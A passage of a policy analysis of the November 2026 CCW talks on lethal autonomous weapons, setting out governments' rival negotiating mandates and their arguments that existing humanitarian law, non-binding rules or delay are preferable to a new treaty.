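Russia objects partly to the forum. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says the resolution pursues an "unacceptable goal", and Russia has since told the CCW that discussing the weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive. But Russia voted against the 2026 resolution even though it asked for negotiations in the CCW, so the forum cannot be its only objection.

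### The rival mandates of November 2026

Governments came to the review conference wanting quite different things:

- Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.
- Schialer, the Peruvian committee chair, proposed thirty days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.
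- The United States wanted a process of five years that would lead to a non-binding text.
- The United Kingdom, France and Germany advocated a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian.
- Russia wanted more discussion.

Despite their different deadlines, the two proposals for a protocol differed by only five days of talks. The larger disagreement was over whether the outcome would be a protocol at all. The American timetable also mattered, because its five years would have run until the next regular review conference, due in 2031. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that timetable, telling the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within fifteen months. Willing states did negotiate the cluster munitions treaty in about that time, from February 2007 to May 2008. But the United States and Russia stayed out of those talks, so the precedent is weak evidence of how fast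 those two would negotiate.

Two reports conflict on the position of France and Germany. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported ten days before the conference that both had joined the fifty-state call for a strict negotiating mandate. France had also said that the September report was a sufficient basis for a mandate to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate others. The two governments may have retreated to a non-binding text during the week to win over Russia and the United States, or the later report may have grouped them too loosely with the British. The October call is the firmer evidence because it was a public commitment. France has certainly moved since April 2018, when it was on the campaign's list of states rejecting negotiations. The two reports agree on the United Kingdom's position.

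Before the conference, a diplomat told Le Poidevin that a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts was also possible, and the parties considered one on the last night.

### Military advantage as a motive

Critics suspect that the opponents just want to keep weapons that give them an advantage. There is plenty of evidence that these governments want them. On 30 September 2026, less than seven weeks before the conference, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and a study led by Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, according to an Intercept report cited in Bot Mutiny. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons. Israel developed the Harpy, which India has bought. South Korean companies built a sentry gun for the border with North Korea that can detect and track people by itself. Russia has apparently begun to use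 AI-guided weapons. In July 2026 an AI-guided Russian drone hit a propane tank at a fuel station, the first such attack that Ukraine has reported, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny.

Some of the evidence in press coverage is less relevant than it looks. The Guardian points to tens of thousands of Israeli and American strikes in Gaza and Iran that used AI-enabled targeting systems. Most such systems, like Lavender, only recommend targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict them.

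American officials have openly cited rivalry as a reason to build autonomous systems. When the Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap ones, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the aim was to overcome China's advantage in numbers. The closest thing to a documented link between rivalry and the treaty is a 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission advised against a ban, partly because it expected Russia and China not to honour one. This was advice to the government, not a statement of its policy.

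Russia has described the advantages of autonomous weapons only in humanitarian terms, as a way to reduce the harm of war. India came closer to admitting a military interest when it asked, in its explanation of vote, for a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives".

The rest is inference, and it is stronger for some states than for others. For the United States, Russia and Israel, it is reasonable to think military advantage plays a large part, because they are investing in the weapons while resisting limits on them. Military advantage explains the British position less well, since the United Kingdom has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Loyalty to Washington might explain it better, though no British statement confirms this.

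Military advantage also doesn't explain why Russia resisted such a mild text. The rolling text would have allowed a weapon like the Harpy under conditions that a competent army could meet, so accepting it would have restricted Russia little on the battlefield. Russia may have worried more about what negotiators would add later, such as a ban on targeting people.

Governments that build autonomous weapons do not always oppose a treaty. Ukraine depends on drones for its survival and is working quickly to make them more autonomous, yet the Guardian lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

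## The arguments that no new treaty is needed

Several governments that oppose a treaty explained why in replies that the Secretary-General collected for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). They mostly argue that existing law is enough, that non-binding rules would work better, or that a treaty would be premature and might even lead to more civilian deaths. Russia, though, also opposes most non-binding rules.

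One test of these arguments is an attack drone that an army launches under a pilot's control. When jamming cuts the radio link, the drone searches for a type of military lorry and dives into the first object that its software matches. Armies have good reason to want such a drone, because a weapon that needs no operator can keep working where the signal fails, as the arms researcher Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The drone fits the expert group's description of LAWS because its users chose only a category of target.

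### Existing law is enough

Three governments supply the premises:

1. Israel wrote in 2024 that IHL fully applies to LAWS and is a sufficient framework for any future use of them in armed conflict.
2. Russia wrote that states already review new weapons under Additional Protocol I and need no special mechanism for LAWS.
3. The United States wrote that states and individuals remain legally responsible when they use autonomous weapons.

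No government at the CCW seriously disputes that IHL applies, but they disagree about how much it settles. Israel wrote that international law contains no requirement of "human control", and that predictability and reliability are not rules of IHL. If that is right, existing law lacks a rule that most states consider essential, and calling the law sufficient means saying that armies can do without that rule. Israel argues that control matters only as a means of obeying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that the right amount depends on the circumstances. This is a fair description of IHL, but it lets each army decide for itself how much control is enough.

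The claim about weapons reviews is weaker. The duty to conduct them comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and it binds only the parties. Russia, which relies on this duty to argue that existing law is adequate, is a party, as are China, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined. Turkey's delegate gave that as the reason for refusing to accept wording from Article 36 in an August 2026 session transcribed by the United Nations (2026).

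Non-parties still have to obey the basic rules on attacks, which bind them as customary law, and they can review weapons voluntarily, as the United States has done since the 1970s. But a government can change a voluntary policy, and outsiders can rarely check what a review found. Russia stresses that Article 36 does not prescribe a method or oblige states to publish the results. In a later paper, Russia (2026) calls this a "flexible and effective approach". Without published results, other governments cannot tell whether a Russian review has ever stopped a weapon.

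Testing is also difficult. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group, warns that simulations give some indication of how simple autonomous weapons will behave but are unreliable for complex ones. A treaty could forbid armies to use complex weapons they cannot test properly, though it would not make testing easier.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. An officer who launches an autonomous drone, reasonably expecting it to hit a military lorry, has shown neither if it hits an ambulance. Courts can also convict commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this doctrine, known as command responsibility, would not apply because a machine cannot commit a crime.

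The United States replies that a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and that automatic logs could make investigations easier. It could add that even a human pilot who bombs the wrong building in good faith commits no crime. Human Rights Watch is probably right that fewer individuals would face punishment as machines make more of the errors. The American reply is legally sound, but victims would struggle to hold a state responsible, since states are largely immune from claims in each other's courts.

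The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a good test of whether general law makes a specific ban unnecessary. International humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but US Army lawyers concluded in a 1988 weapons review that using lasers against people was lawful. Lasers designed to blind permanently were not banned until the CCW's parties adopted the protocol seven years later.

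Treaty sceptics can read the protocol on blinding lasers differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, uses it to illustrate the view that IHL regulates a weapon's effects and not its technology, since armies still use lasers. That view is only partly right, because although the protocol allows range-finders and other military lasers, it bans a weapon based on what it was designed to do and also prohibits its transfer. A protocol on autonomous weapons could work the same way, but it would be harder to write because blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon, whereas armies can add autonomy to almost anything.

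Present law already requires the commander who launches the drone to have good grounds to believe that lorries of this type, anywhere the drone can reach, are military objectives. If civilians drive the same model there, the commander may have to restrict the search or choose another weapon. The commander must also weigh the expected civilian harm and take feasible precautions. But once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Existing law does not specify whether the commander must therefore fit the drone with a timer.

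### Non-binding rules are better

The United States and India supply most of this argument:

1. Non-binding rules are faster. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by May 2024.
2. They are easier to adapt. The United States warned that definitions based on technical criteria may become obsolete, and India's *Working Paper* (2025) supports voluntary best practices and national implementation.
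3. The powers that matter will accept them. India could support a politically binding instrument, said its ambassador, Ray (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, but much more work had to come before treaty negotiations.

Governments have produced several such texts, as well as national policies:

| Text | Who is behind it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
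| Eleven guiding principles, 2019 | The expert group, by consensus | IHL applies to all weapons; humans remain responsible; the way people and machines work together should ensure compliance |
| Principles and good practices, 2022 | The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom | A guide for states, based on the group's earlier conclusions |
| Draft articles, 2023 | The same six and Poland | No systems designed to attack civilians or to cause invariably excessive harm; users must rely on autonomy in good faith and with due diligence |
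| Political declaration, 2023 | The United States and the states that endorsed it | Ten measures for all military AI, including testing and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012, updated in January 2023 | The US Department of Defense, for its own forces | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; realistic testing; senior approval before development and again before fielding, with exceptions |

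The speed advantage is real but smaller than it looks. The American declaration took about as long to collect its fifty endorsements as willing states had taken to negotiate the cluster munitions treaty. States can also update treaties, as the CCW's parties did when they rewrote their protocol on mines in 1996. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time. Changing a treaty is slower, but that protects its rules from a change of government. A state that leaves the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year is up, it generally remains bound until the war ends.

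The claim about acceptance is easier to test, because governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the non-binding text, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that about sixty countries supported each of the two earlier texts.

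More countries signed later. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 signatories by the end of February, and the Spanish foreign ministry's list for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. They include the more moderate sceptics of a treaty (the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey) but none of the firm opponents (the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel).

Some governments may not have signed for reasons unrelated to the text. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Russia, the treaty's most persistent opponent, objects to the summits themselves. It calls them "destructive" because, in its view, a limited group writes standards that it would later impose on everyone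 else, and it asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI is "responsible". In 2024 Russia had also called it premature to negotiate "rules of behaviour" for LAWS, so non-binding rules would not be an easy compromise with it.

All the major powers accepted the eleven guiding principles, probably because the principles were broad. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the principles left open whether a treaty, a political declaration or clearer guidance on existing law should follow. Non-binding texts can still have value. Blanchard reports that some policymakers see them as steps towards later law, because they can influence behaviour and create a shared understanding. The 2026 draft supports this view, as much of it developed ideas from the guiding principles.

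The draft articles add the most useful provisions for the drone. A commander who relies on the software must do so in good faith and with due diligence, and whether that reliance is lawful may depend on the expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. The commander should also consider changing the time or place of the attack and monitoring the weapon, though monitoring is impossible once the link fails. India suggests automatic deactivation as a voluntary safeguard, which would work without a link.

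Under the Pentagon's original 2012 directive, if an unmanned aircraft was meant to fire only at targets an operator had selected, its designers had to ensure that it would not choose new ones after losing contact. A drone meant to select and attack targets on its own generally needed senior approval as an autonomous weapon. These rules were more specific than anything in the CCW's guiding principles, but they applied only to American forces.

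### A treaty would be premature or harmful

This argument combines a case for waiting with a case against restrictions:

1. States have not agreed what an autonomous weapon is, so they cannot know what they would be regulating.
2. The technology is still changing, so rules written now might not fit later weapons.
3. Autonomous weapons may make fewer mistakes than people, so restricting them could cost civilian lives.

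The governments that make this argument differ over what would have to happen first, and how much a treaty should cover.

Russia says that discussing restrictions is premature until states share a "basic language". Its 2024 definition covers only fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any operator involvement. This would probably exclude the Harpy and the example drone, since both are munitions that destroy themselves in the attack. Russia also says that LAWS can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state and by "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Treaty supporters would object to treating moral attitudes as a source of error, because they sometimes lead soldiers to refuse unlawful orders.

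India accepts binding arms-control treaties in principle, and would ban the use of fully autonomous LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. But it wants precise definitions, and it wants the rules to cover only lethal systems designed for use against humans. It would exclude uncrewed vehicles and existing weapons that a human operates or supervises. A drone designed to find and attack lorries might therefore escape regulation even if it kills the driver. India says better targeting could reduce civilian deaths, but does not claim that this makes regulation unnecessary. In November 2025 India still considered a binding instrument premature, according to *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

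Israel makes the most general argument. It says that states should proceed carefully because expectations of the technology can change, and that the weapons may serve military and humanitarian purposes. It does not say how stable the technology must be before negotiations can begin.

The United States makes the most developed argument that no new treaty is needed. It wants states to clarify how existing law applies, then look for gaps, and only then consider new rules. It fears that a ban would hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. In its view, better sensors could identify targets more accurately, and commanders who are risking a machine instead of soldiers may have time to gather more information before they strike.

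By 2026 the lack of a definition had become a poor reason not to negotiate. In August an American delegate told the expert group that it was "very close" on describing LAWS, and the group agreed on a description the following month. States still disagreed about matters such as lethality and which systems to exclude. According to the United Nations transcript, the African Group replied that states could settle their differences during negotiations, and Italy proposed leaving detailed characterisation and possible exclusions until then. The cluster munitions treaty is a precedent, because its negotiators settled at the final conference which weapons to exempt. A government may still reasonably want to know a treaty's scope in advance, but it can refuse to join if it dislikes the definition.

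Uncertainty about future technology is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against limits on how a weapon is used. A limit on how long a drone may search for a target, for instance, would make sense whatever algorithm guides it. If states wait, armies may come to depend on autonomous weapons and become harder to persuade to accept limits.

The argument that autonomous weapons could help protect civilians deserves to be taken seriously, but the evidence for it so far is thin. The sponsors of a 2025 draft resolution at the United Nations accepted that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. The United States points to Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that armed forces have used for decades without legal controversy. But in 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen, and a Pentagon advisory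 panel later found that crews had learned to trust the software. These systems also mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, so they are a poor guide to how a drone would perform on a road full of civilian traffic.

The war in Ukraine gives little support to either side. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis of the Russian position, reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and that such casualties rose by 120 percent in a year. This is strong evidence against any claim that precise weapons protect civilians by themselves. But people controlled many of the drones, and some of these operators deliberately attacked civilians, so the figures cannot show whether autonomous weapons would do better or worse. For treaty supporters, the deliberate attacks also show that a human at the controls does not guarantee lawful attacks.

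If the rolling text became a treaty, states would have to limit the drone's targets, search area, flight time and number of attacks. Because nobody can reach the drone after the link fails, it would also need a way to disable itself. The commander could still use it within those limits. Investigators would have an easier job, because it is simpler to establish whether a drone had a timer and a boundary than whether its commander took every feasible precaution.

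Stronger proposals would restrict the drone further. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a lorry of a model that civilians also drive probably would not. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit systems that target people "whether by design or in practice". Depending on how negotiators defined "in practice", this could rule out attacks on any vehicle with a driver.

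### Disagreement about the law and about writing it down

Some of these disputes are about what existing law requires. Israel denies that the law contains a separate duty of human control. Turkey does not accept that most of the obligations in the expert group's draft were already customary law, and Russia disputes how human rights law interacts with IHL in war. On these points a treaty might create new obligations for at least some states, so a government that says existing law is enough may simply not want to be bound by more.

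Other disputes are only about whether to write down law that governments already accept. The United States, India and Russia all agree that nobody may use autonomous weapons indiscriminately. The American draft articles contain prohibitions, so the United States could support a treaty based on them without giving up its reading of the law. Its stated objection is to timing. At the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), its delegate said states had to finish clarifying the law before they could responsibly negotiate a binding instrument.

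Russia's position is harder to reconcile with its legal argument. In 2021 Russia called existing regulation sufficient, and in 2023 it told the United Nations that it opposed any binding instrument on LAWS. Under one draft at the November 2026 talks, the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary", according to Løvold. Russia still refused to negotiate, although a government that considers existing law adequate might have welcomed such a text.

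Writing the law down would also reduce each government's freedom to interpret it. Russia already lists limits on targets, duration and area, along with timely deactivation, among the ways to control LAWS, and the rolling text contained much the same measures. The main disagreement is that Russia wants each state to choose which of them to use.
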